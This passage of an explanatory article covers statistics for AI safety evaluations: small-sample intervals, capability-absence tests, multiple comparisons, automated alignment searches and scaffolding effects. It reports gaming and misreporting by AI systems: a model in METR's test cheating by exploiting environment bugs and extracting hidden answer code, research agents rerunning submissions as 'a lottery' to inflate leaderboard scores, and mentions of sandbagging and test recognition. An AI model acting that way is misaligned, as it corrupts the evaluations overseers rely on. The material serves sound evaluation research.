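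### Error bars with few data points

When a team observes no unsafe runs, the usual standard error is zero, so the 95% interval is 0% to 0%, as if the team were certain. With a few unsafe runs, the interval can extend below zero, as it does with one, two or three unsafe runs out of 40.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that these are signs of a wider problem with the normal approximation in small tests. They simulated a model answering sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets from each, 80,000 in all. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

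The shortfall in coverage is much worse for rare behaviour. If a model acts unsafely in 1% of runs, 100 runs have a 37% chance of containing no unsafe ones. The interval then has zero width and sits at zero, so it misses the true rate. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single rate. The *Wilson interval* calculates the standard error at each possible true rate instead of at the observed one, and keeps the rates that fit the data:

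(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96. The other alternative is a Bayesian interval, with a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After S unsafe runs out of n, the posterior distribution of the rate is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval contains its middle 95%.

| Unsafe runs (invented) | Usual 95% interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
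|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0.1% to 8.6% |
| 2 of 40 | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% | 1.5% to 16.5% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0.01% to 1.2% |

The upper limits for 300 runs are slightly above the 1% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end.

The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because it assumes all rates are equally likely and the simulated rates came from that same distribution. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. The Wilson interval makes no such assumption and also did well. But the choice of prior matters when there are no unsafe runs. Another common prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, lowers the upper limit for 300 runs from 1.2% to about 0.8%.

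In small tests with related questions, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups of questions had the right coverage. The results for paired comparisons were similar, so a team with 40 scenarios should check its paired result with a Bayesian model. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works for thousands of questions, but argue that the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse for large tests.

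### Concluding that a capability is absent

Some developers and regulators want to know whether a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) turns this into a claim that a team can test. The team chooses a safety threshold p₀ and tries to show that the model succeeds at the dangerous task less often than that. In the one-sided test, the team starts by assuming that the true success rate is p₀ or higher. If it observes k successes in n independent trials, it rejects this assumption when the probability of k or fewer successes would be at most 5% under it.

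When there are no successes, the rule of three can be used in reverse to find how many trials are needed. A threshold of 1% requires 299 trials without a success, 473 if the team allows one success, and 628 if it allows two. A model whose true rate is well below the threshold can still fail. At a true rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a success, and at 0.1% the chance is 74%. A team that expects an occasional success should therefore plan for more than the minimum number of trials.

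Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which the team checks the evidence as it goes along. It is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two rates explain the results so far:

ratio = (p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − k)

Here p₁ is a rate safely below the threshold. Suppose p₀ is 1% and p₁ is 0.1%. Each failed attempt at the dangerous task multiplies the ratio by about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the team can stop at 20 and conclude that the rate is below the threshold. The ratio reaches 20 after 332 trials without a success, and one success adds about 254 trials. The team can also set a lower limit on the ratio at which it gives up.

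The sequential test allows this kind of early stopping, unlike an ordinary test, because its limit accounts for the repeated checks. In this example, it needs 332 trials if there are no successes, while a fixed test that tolerates one success needs 473. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. Some models will take longer than the average, so a team with a fixed budget can't count on the full saving.

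Testing several capabilities gives a model more chances to pass by luck. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities, and the tests are independent, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one at the 5% level. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, which raises the minimum for ten capabilities from 299 to 528 trials each. The Simes correction is less strict. It orders the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/10, the next with 10%/10, and so on. On its own, a significant Simes result shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold.

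A team needs a correction if it will announce each capability it has ruled out. If it will claim only that all ten capabilities are below their thresholds, and only when all ten tests pass, each test can stay at 5%. This is because a model that exceeds any one threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all ten.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published data. They report that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support negative findings at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their abstract doesn't name these evaluations.

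### When the runs are not independent

The one-sided test, the sequential test and the rule of three all assume independent runs, which is often unrealistic. Suppose the 300 safe runs consist of ten runs on each of 30 scenarios. If each scenario always produced the same behaviour, the team would have only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit for similar scenarios would be 9.5% instead of 1%. If the correlation between runs were 0.3, as in the main invented example, the limit would be roughly 2% to 4%, depending on how the team models the differences between scenarios.

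The team can check whether unsafe runs cluster in a few scenarios only if some runs are unsafe. With a count of zero, it has to take the correlation between runs of the same scenario from similar tests, or use as many different scenarios as possible, with one run each. Three hundred separate scenarios would support the 1% limit if they were a random sample of the situations the team cares about.

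### What more runs cannot cover

Even independent runs give no evidence about kinds of scenario that the test leaves out. If the team never tests a kind of scenario that makes up 5% of real use, and the model is always unsafe in it, the model's overall unsafe rate is at least 5%, however many safe runs the team has from the other 95%. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) found such gaps when it sorted existing benchmark questions by the capabilities and propensities that matter under the EU's AI Act. None of the questions covered doing AI research, self-replication or collusion with other AI systems.

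A count of zero may also mean that unsafe actions occurred but were missed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, as well as how many patients it included and for how long. If an AI judge misses half of all unsafe actions at random, a count of zero in 300 runs is consistent with a true rate of about 2%. If the judge always misses one kind of unsafe action, the count puts no upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

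Runs in which an agent breaks down, as some did in the data-leakage test, don't lower the limit either. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate phones, therefore also reports the safety rate for only the cases with a relevant action. If an agent took no unsafe actions in 300 runs but did nothing useful in 200 of them, the limit is about 3%, based on the remaining 100.

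Evaluators may also miss a capability because they used poor prompts or tools, or because the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore says that a claim of inability needs an argument for why the evaluation was sufficient, and that confidence in the claim should fall as a model's results approach the danger threshold. Similarly, in a 2026 review, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR still agreed with that conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

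Worst cases are even harder to rule out, because an attacker will look for the scenario in which the model fails, and the failure rate there may be very different from the average across a sample of scenarios. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour that evaluators find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A developer with 300 safe runs can claim an unsafe rate below about 1% in situations like those it sampled, if the runs were independent and the judge was reliable. It needs other evidence, such as deliberate attempts to make the model fail, before it can say much about other situations.

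## False positives from choosing what to aggregate

All the calculations so far assume that the team decided what to count before it saw any results. Evaluators often decide afterwards which runs to keep, which scenarios to group together or which model should judge the outputs, a practice called *selective aggregation*. Each of these choices adds another way for noise to produce a significant result, and the usual p-value doesn't correct for this. A team can therefore report an effect that doesn't exist even if it had an honest reason for every choice.

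### Testing many behaviours

Suppose a fine-tune does nothing, and a team tests its effect on 20 behaviours. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no significant difference. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 36% (0.95^20), so the team has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If the team reports only improvements, the chance is still about 40%. Real behaviours overlap, which lowers these figures, but the chance of a false positive stays well above 5% unless the behaviours are nearly identical.

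Trying several interventions also makes a false positive more likely. The fine-tune in the invented example had a p-value of 0.06, and the team may have tried two others first. If all three had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the team would get at least one p-value of 0.06 or lower 17% of the time.

### Reporting the best of several passes

In the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the scores of an unchanged agent had a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who compares the best of ten passes of a new agent with the average of an old one will therefore see a gain of about 2.3 points on average, even if the two agents are identical. Using the average of the ten passes instead avoids this bias.

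The problem is worse in small safety tests. In the invented example, the unsafe rate on a single pass through the 40 scenarios has a standard deviation of 4.0 points due to noise between runs. The best of ten passes by the original model would have an unsafe rate of about 6% instead of 12%, which is a bigger drop than the fine-tune seemed to produce.

### Stopping when the result is significant

Suppose the team plans ten passes per arm, but calculates a p-value after every second pass and stops as soon as the value is below 0.05. If the fine-tune has no effect, these five checks produce a false positive about 14% of the time instead of 5%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each check includes all the data from the earlier ones. With 20 checks the rate is about 25%, and a team that kept adding passes and checking indefinitely would eventually find a significant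 result.

Adding runs because the first result narrowly missed significance also raises the false-positive rate. If the team in the invented example had planned to double its runs whenever the first 800 didn't give a significant result, its false-positive rate would have been about 8%.

### Excluding runs

In the invented example, the improvement would have been significant in the naive calculation with one fewer unsafe run, so the team could change the result by excluding a single unsafe run in which a tool timed out. The timeout may be a good reason to exclude that run, but the team might not have looked for a reason if the run had been safe.

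Dropping whole scenarios changes the result faster. If the team removed the two scenarios with the least favourable differences, perhaps because they seemed unrealistic, the estimated effect would typically rise from 4 to about 5.4 points, and the p-value of the paired comparison would fall to about 0.01.

METR (2026) had to choose between exclusion rules when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. It was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

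| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a long time horizon, so it was not a neutral choice. Counting the runs as successes gave an estimate far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

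METR already had a standard rule, so it didn't choose the 11.3-hour figure after seeing the alternatives. A developer without such a rule could have reported any of the three figures and given a plausible reason for it.

### Choosing subgroups

The team might divide its 40 scenarios into five kinds of task with eight scenarios each. If the fine-tune does nothing, there is a 23% chance that at least one kind will show a significant effect. In that case, the largest reduction among the five will average about 5.5 points, because the difference for each kind has a standard error of about 4.7 points.

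A significant p-value in refund tasks and a nonsignificant one in email tasks don't show that the fine-tune works only for refunds. To support that claim, a team has to test the difference between the two effects. That difference has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it would have to be about 13 points to be significant.

### Choosing the scorer

A team can also score the same outputs with several judge models and report the most favourable result. Judges mostly agree, so this raises the false positive rate less than testing unrelated behaviours does. If the test results from three judges have a correlation of 0.8, the chance of at least one false positive is about 10%. The conclusions can still depend heavily on the judge. In one study of refusals, using a different scorer would have changed four of five findings.

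*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) distinguishes LLM hacking from *p-hacking*, in which a researcher tries different analyses of the same data until one is significant. Choosing another judge or prompt changes the data. The two risks add up, because a team can first choose the judge and then the analysis. The paper also counts false negatives as LLM hacking. A developer hoping to report "no significant increase in unsafe behaviour" would benefit from a noisy judge, which could hide a real increase.

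### Forking paths

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in 2013 that a researcher can have this problem after running only one test. They called it "the garden of forking paths".

Suppose a team notices that the unsafe rate fell mainly in scenarios involving money, and thinks of a good reason why the fine-tune should work there. It runs one test on those scenarios and reports the p-value. If the rate had fallen mainly in the email scenarios, the team would have thought of a reason for that and tested those instead. With just two independent groups to choose between, testing the one with the larger difference raises the false-positive rate from 5% to almost 10%. A p-value describes how often chance would produce such a result if the team had followed the same procedure on other data, so it has to account for the tests the team would have run on that data.

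Each choice multiplies the number of possible analyses. Three judges, two exclusion rules, two ways of averaging and six sets of scenarios (all 40, or any one of the five kinds) give 72. Climate scientists have a similar freedom when they choose which eruptions to average over.

In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) list model specifications, prompts, data preparation and analysis among the hidden choices in trials that measure how AI affects people's performance. They cite evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original results. Competent analysts can analyse the same data differently even when they don't want a particular answer.

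### The case for exploring

But research depends on noticing things nobody planned to look for. Evaluators can't list in advance every way a model might misbehave, so a team that examined only its planned measures would miss most surprises. Gelman and Loken accepted this and said they could hardly pre-register analyses for most of their own projects.

The objection is a good reason to explore, but not to report exploratory analyses as if they had been planned. Unlike researchers who study elections or recessions, AI evaluators can usually generate new data within days, so they can explore one set of runs freely and test their findings on another.

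How much evidence is needed for a surprising result depends on what the team will do with it. If one of 20 behaviours seems to have become more dangerous, a false alarm leads only to a follow-up test, so it makes sense to investigate without correcting for multiple comparisons. But if one seems to have become safer and the developer wants to rely on that improvement, a false positive could mean deploying an ineffective safeguard.

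### Writing the plan down first

In a *pre-registration*, a team commits to its hypothesis and analysis before it collects data, usually in a dated public document. In the invented example, the plan would name the 40 scenarios, the number of runs, the judge, the rule for runs that crash, the main measure and the statistical test. The team can still run other analyses, as long as it labels them exploratory.

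Pre-registration can commit a team to a poor plan. For example, an exclusion rule that seemed sensible may discard all the difficult scenarios. The team should then report both the planned and revised results and explain the change.

A more serious weakness of preregistration is that a researcher can run a released language model at any time, look at the results and revise the analysis as often as necessary, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out. A plan dated before the official experiment therefore doesn't show that the researcher hadn't already seen the answer. The paper proposes committing to an analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. A team testing a fine-tune could register its plan before training the model, or ask an outside body to write the scenarios and keep them secret until the test.

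Kelly and colleagues want an independent party to verify that a pre-registration is complete and predates data collection. They also set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which would lower the chance of at least one false positive in 20 tests from 64% to about 10%. In the invented example, this threshold would raise the number of scenarios needed to detect a 4-point effect with 80% power from 89 to 150.

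### Confirming the result on fresh data

A team can explore one part of its data and keep the rest for a final test. If it runs only one test on the second part, the false-positive rate there stays at 5%, whatever it tried on the first. Splitting the 40 scenarios of the invented example in half would leave 20 for the final test and lower the chance of detecting a 4-point effect from 47% to 27%. Writing new scenarios for the final test is usually better.

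The kind of new data a team needs depends on what it selected. If it picked the best of ten passes, new runs on the same scenarios will remove the bias. If it picked the most favourable kind of scenario and wants to generalise about that kind, it needs new scenarios of that kind. If it trained five models and kept the safest, new evaluation runs can show whether that model really is safe, but only training more models with the same recipe can show whether the recipe usually produces such models.

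If a team gets a disappointing result on the final test, adjusts the fine-tune, and tests again on the same data, the second attempt is no longer a test on fresh data.

### Correcting for the number of tests

A team that reports several results from the same data can again divide 0.05 by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method that controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false positives among the results a team announces.

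The Benjamini-Hochberg method orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With eight tests, the limit for the smallest is 0.05 × 1/8, for the next 0.05 × 2/8, and so on. The team finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

| Behaviour (invented) | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a password | 0.002 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
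| Deletes files without asking | 0.008 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 |
| Hides a failed task | 0.017 | 0.00625 | 0.01875 |
| Flatters the user | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.025 |
| Spends money without permission | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.03125 |
| Reveals a home address | 0.20 | 0.00625 | 0.0375 |
| Obeys instructions hidden in a web page | 0.45 | 0.00625 | 0.04375 |
| Invents a source | 0.81 | 0.00625 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, the team would announce five improvements. With the Benjamini–Hochberg method it would announce the first three, and with Bonferroni only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg method uses the same thresholds as the Simes correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer, but it produces a list of effects. Its guarantee holds on average over many such lists, not for these three results in particular, and it requires the tests to be independent or positively related.

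Both corrections reduce power. A test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect on its own has only about a 53% chance after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. That loss may be acceptable before a release, when a single false claim of safety could be harmful. Controlling the false discovery rate usually makes more sense for choosing which effects to study further. A team that cares mainly about one behaviour can name it in advance and test it at 0.05 without correction.

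Hierarchical models, which Gelman generally prefers, are another solution because they shrink the most favourable of many noisy results. All of these methods need a full list of what the team tried, so none of them works if the team leaves out the tests that found nothing.

### Planning when to stop

A team that wants to check its results early can set a stricter threshold for each check to keep the total false-positive rate at 5%. The table compares the ordinary threshold with two standard designs for five equally spaced checks.

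| Check | False positives so far at a 0.05 threshold | Pocock limit | O'Brien–Fleming limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The Pocock design makes it easier to stop early, but a team that reaches the fifth check needs about 23% more runs than an ordinary experiment with the same power. The O'Brien–Fleming design adds about 3%, because it allows an early stop only for overwhelming results. In both designs, an effect that leads to an early stop is likely to look larger than it is.

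### Reporting every reasonable analysis

A team can run every analysis it considers reasonable, rather than choosing one, and plot the estimates from smallest to largest. The psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson call this a *specification curve*. If nearly all 72 analyses in the example above gave an effect between 3 and 5 points, the result wouldn't depend much on the team's choices, but if the estimates ranged from −1 to 7 points, readers would want to know which choices mattered. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are a small-scale version of this, and they showed that the treatment of cheating mattered more than anything else METR could have refined.

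The curve still depends on which analyses the team considers reasonable, and adding many weak ones can hide a real effect. It also doesn't provide a p-value. The 72 analyses all use the same runs, so 50 significant results among them don't count as 50 independent confirmations.

### Repeating the selection on shuffled labels

A *permutation test* can supply the missing p-value by measuring how often the team's whole procedure would find an equally impressive result if the fine-tune did nothing. In that case the labels "original" and "fine-tuned" would be arbitrary, and swapping them would make no difference apart from chance. The test works as follows:

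1. Run all 72 analyses on the real data and record the smallest p-value.
2. For each scenario, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the labels of the two models' results.
3. Run all 72 analyses on the relabelled data and again record the smallest p-value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for instance 999.
5. Count how often the relabelled data gave a p-value at least as small as the real data did.

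Suppose the smallest p-value in the real data is 0.01, and 119 of the 999 relabelled data sets have a smallest p-value of 0.01 or lower. The real data count as one more arrangement, so the corrected p-value is 120/1,000, or 0.12. A Bonferroni correction would multiply 0.01 by 72, giving 0.72. The permutation test is less severe because it accounts for how much the analyses overlap.

The calculation takes little compute because it needs no new runs. But the team has to write its whole procedure as a program, including choices it made by eye, and the test can't correct for any choice the program leaves out.

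The team also has to shuffle labels at the level its claim is about. Swapping labels by scenario tests a claim about these two models, but testing a claim about the training recipe requires shuffling labels across whole models. With three models trained with the intervention and three without, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10 and no result could be significant at the 0.05 level. Five models in each arm allow 252 arrangements and p-values as low as 0.008.

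### Automated search for interventions

Researchers now use AI agents to invent and test safety interventions, so they can try hundreds instead of a handful. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, searched separately for ways to mitigate ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and applied them to a small open model. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and posted the result on a shared leaderboard. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure. The winning methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

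Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. As a rough estimate, if the original model scores 50% on four benchmarks with 200 questions each, noise in the score would be about 3.5% of the gap. The best of 150 equally good methods would then appear to close about 9 percentage points more of the gap than it really did. That is a large error for the weakest winner, at 26%, but it can't explain results of 80% or 90%.

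#### How they chose and tested the winners

For each failure, Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark out of the search, and the agents never saw it. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the original model on this benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect, the probability of ten improvements out of ten would have been about 1 in 1,000.

They then chose among the top three methods by their scores on the unseen benchmark, so those scores were no longer a fresh test of the chosen method. For a fresh test, they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model improvises conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the responses. They did not use these audits to choose methods. The chosen methods did better than the original models for almost every failure and conversation length.

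This is good evidence that the searches found real improvements, but weaker evidence that the winner was better than its competitors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard 100 times each. Lower scores are safer. For deception, the original model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The winners were little or no safer than the methods near the middle, but four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether this is generally true.

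Searching on one benchmark worked much worse. In one search that used a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks it had not been optimised for, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. More runs on the first benchmark wouldn't have revealed this, because the improvement was real but specific to that benchmark.

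The comparison with human researchers also gives the agents an advantage. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who couldn't revise them after seeing results. They then compared the best of a few human ideas per failure with the best of roughly 150 from the agents. They don't treat this as a direct comparison.

#### Lucky reruns and narrow passes

Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a higher score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these reruns reached the top three for its failure, and none became the reported method.

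A safety check can also select methods that pass by chance. In a longer search on a 72-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse measurably more harmless requests. Twelve rejected methods scored higher than the eventual winner, and all 12 had failed this check. The winner passed it by 0.001 on a ten-point scale, and Chen and colleagues accept that noise may have affected the verdict.

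The checks on general ability had a similar weakness. The methods reported from the ten main searches all lowered the model's score for following instructions, but each drop was small enough that its confidence interval overlapped with the original score, so ten separate tests found no significant loss. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would have fallen only about once in 1,000 times. The revised paper adds "largely" to the first version's claim that the methods preserve general abilities.

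In another experiment, an agent tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on the best set scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimised the Petri score directly, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

#### An earlier search

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier let nine agents search for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked and received a score each time. The agents' best method recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered at most 23%.

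The agents never saw the test labels, but they could have their submissions scored as often as they liked. This still let them adapt their methods to the test set, for instance by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of searching.

They then tried two of the methods on new kinds of data. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the leading methods on a production model, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted it well enough, so this doesn't show that the method is useless at that scale.

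A permutation test of a whole search is rarely practical because it would need hundreds of searches. Chen and colleagues paid $4 per hour for each agent, and at that rate a search with five agents working for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting compute for training. Testing the winner once on new scenarios costs far less.

Retesting on fresh data can remove the bias from selecting a lucky result, but it can't remove an error that the new test shares with the old one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. For example, if every benchmark rewards a model for sounding cautious, a method that only makes it sound cautious will pass them all, even if the team carefully corrects for the number of candidates the agents tried.

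## Repeatable differences that have another cause

A fine-tuned model could score 4 points safer than the original in every new experiment and still behave no more safely outside the test. The judge might miss unsafe actions because the model now writes in a different style, or the model might have become better at recognising tests. More runs would only measure the 4 points more precisely, because every run would contain the same error.

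In late 2024, government testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave one model the same school mathematics problems and got different results. They traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and limited answer length. David Gringras describes this in a February 2026 forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, and says it led him to study how much testing conditions affect safety scores.

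### A fall in safety scores from missing answer options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, revised October 2026) tests whether a model's safety scores change when a developer puts the model inside a scaffold. Gringras preregistered his hypotheses and main analysis, and collected 60,112 scored answers from six models that were among the best in February 2026.

Gringras tested the models on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a third for sycophancy. The fourth checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Gringras compared direct prompting with three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first one's draft. Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate "worker" call, and combines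 the answers in a final call.

With direct prompting, 75.9% of answers were safe, compared with 68.6% under map-reduce. That is a fall of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The fall was significant in all 18 analyses of the main specification curve. A wider exploratory curve had 384 analyses, and the fall was significant in 233 of the 256 that included map-reduce. Chance clearly wasn't the explanation, and a reader could have concluded that splitting up tasks weakens a model's safety training.

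Gringras then recorded the text each call received in a sample of runs. Half of the 150 questions entering map-reduce had marked answer options, but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts did. The workers were answering open questions, and the final call, which received the options, had to turn their answers into a choice. In BBQ, for example, the right choice is often an option such as "Not answerable", which most workers did not receive.

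To test this explanation, he added the options to every worker prompt, with a note to take them into account. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions this way.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct prompting | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
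| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, the five models recovered 103 of the 173 safe answers they had lost, or about 60%. This is good evidence that much of the fall on these two benchmarks came from what the workers saw, but it doesn't show that missing options caused all of it. The shares for single models are imprecise (4% to 67% for GPT-5.2), and Llama 4 recovered none. Some of the recovery could also have come from the note to consider the options, which changed the prompt. A version with a similar note but no options would have separated the effect of the note from that of the options.

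Gringras also gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. Scores on the open form were higher by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. If map-reduce only turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA should have risen, but they fell by about 8 and 19 points. The drop may instead have come from a mismatch between the workers' open answers and the options in the final call, though he didn't test this directly. A program read off the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open ones, so the gaps between the forms also include a difference in scoring.

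The February post had gone further and attributed the scaffold finding to question format, because the scaffold had almost no effect when both arms used the same format. But the scaffold in that comparison gave every worker the full question, so it lacked the step that removed the options. The revised paper no longer draws this conclusion. In the revision, the format gap on BBQ also shrank from 16.2 to 4.8 points, and Gringras removed 2,000 answers labelled as Gemini 3 Pro that had come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

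The 7.3-point difference still matters to a company that uses this kind of map-reduce, because its system will do worse on these tests. But the difference is weak evidence that the models became more biased or less honest.

### Averages, scorers and a single safety score

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the score pooled across benchmarks by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the 2-point margin for equivalence. Only four of the 12 comparisons on single benchmarks passed the equivalence test. The multi-agent scaffold, for example, lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1.

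Map-reduce also moved two models' sycophancy scores in opposite directions, as mentioned earlier. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4, while the average over five models rose by 0.4 points. Gringras found a possible reason in the sub-questions. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of them and Llama in about a quarter, and both models were more sycophantic when they did so. But the questions that led a model to repeat these details may have differed in other ways, and he treats the finding as exploratory. Llama's gain also may not show that it became more independent, since a scaffold that made answers more random could raise a score as low as 11%.

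The choice of scorer mattered at least as much. An earlier version of the paper used a program that detected refusals by keyword, although the registered plan specified a judge model. The program often misclassified long refusals that gave reasons as partial compliance. Switching to the judge changed the four findings in the previous section. For example, a 14.2-point decline in one of DeepSeek's scores became a 3.6-point rise, and the rate at which sub-calls seemed to leak harmful information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

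Gringras also asked whether a single score could summarise a model's safety. He calculated a reliability coefficient, which in simplified form is

G = V_model / (V_model + V_error)

V_model is the variance of lasting differences between models, and V_error is the variance from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the test. If G is near 1, models would rank similarly on other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind, and if it is near 0, the ranking depends almost entirely on which ones the evaluator picked. His estimate of G was 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879). That is too uncertain to show that a combined score is useless, but it gives a developer no good reason to base a release decision on one.

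Gringras lists several limits. He built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models, and small design choices may have favoured it. Without Opus, the map-reduce effect shrinks to 5.6 points but remains highly significant, while the effects of the other two scaffolds lose significance. Each scaffold came with its own prompts, so the results apply to the scaffold and prompts together, not to the scaffold's structure alone. The scaffolds were also simpler than commercial ones, and the benchmarks don't cover more serious risks such as deception or help with weapons.

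### When a model recognises the test

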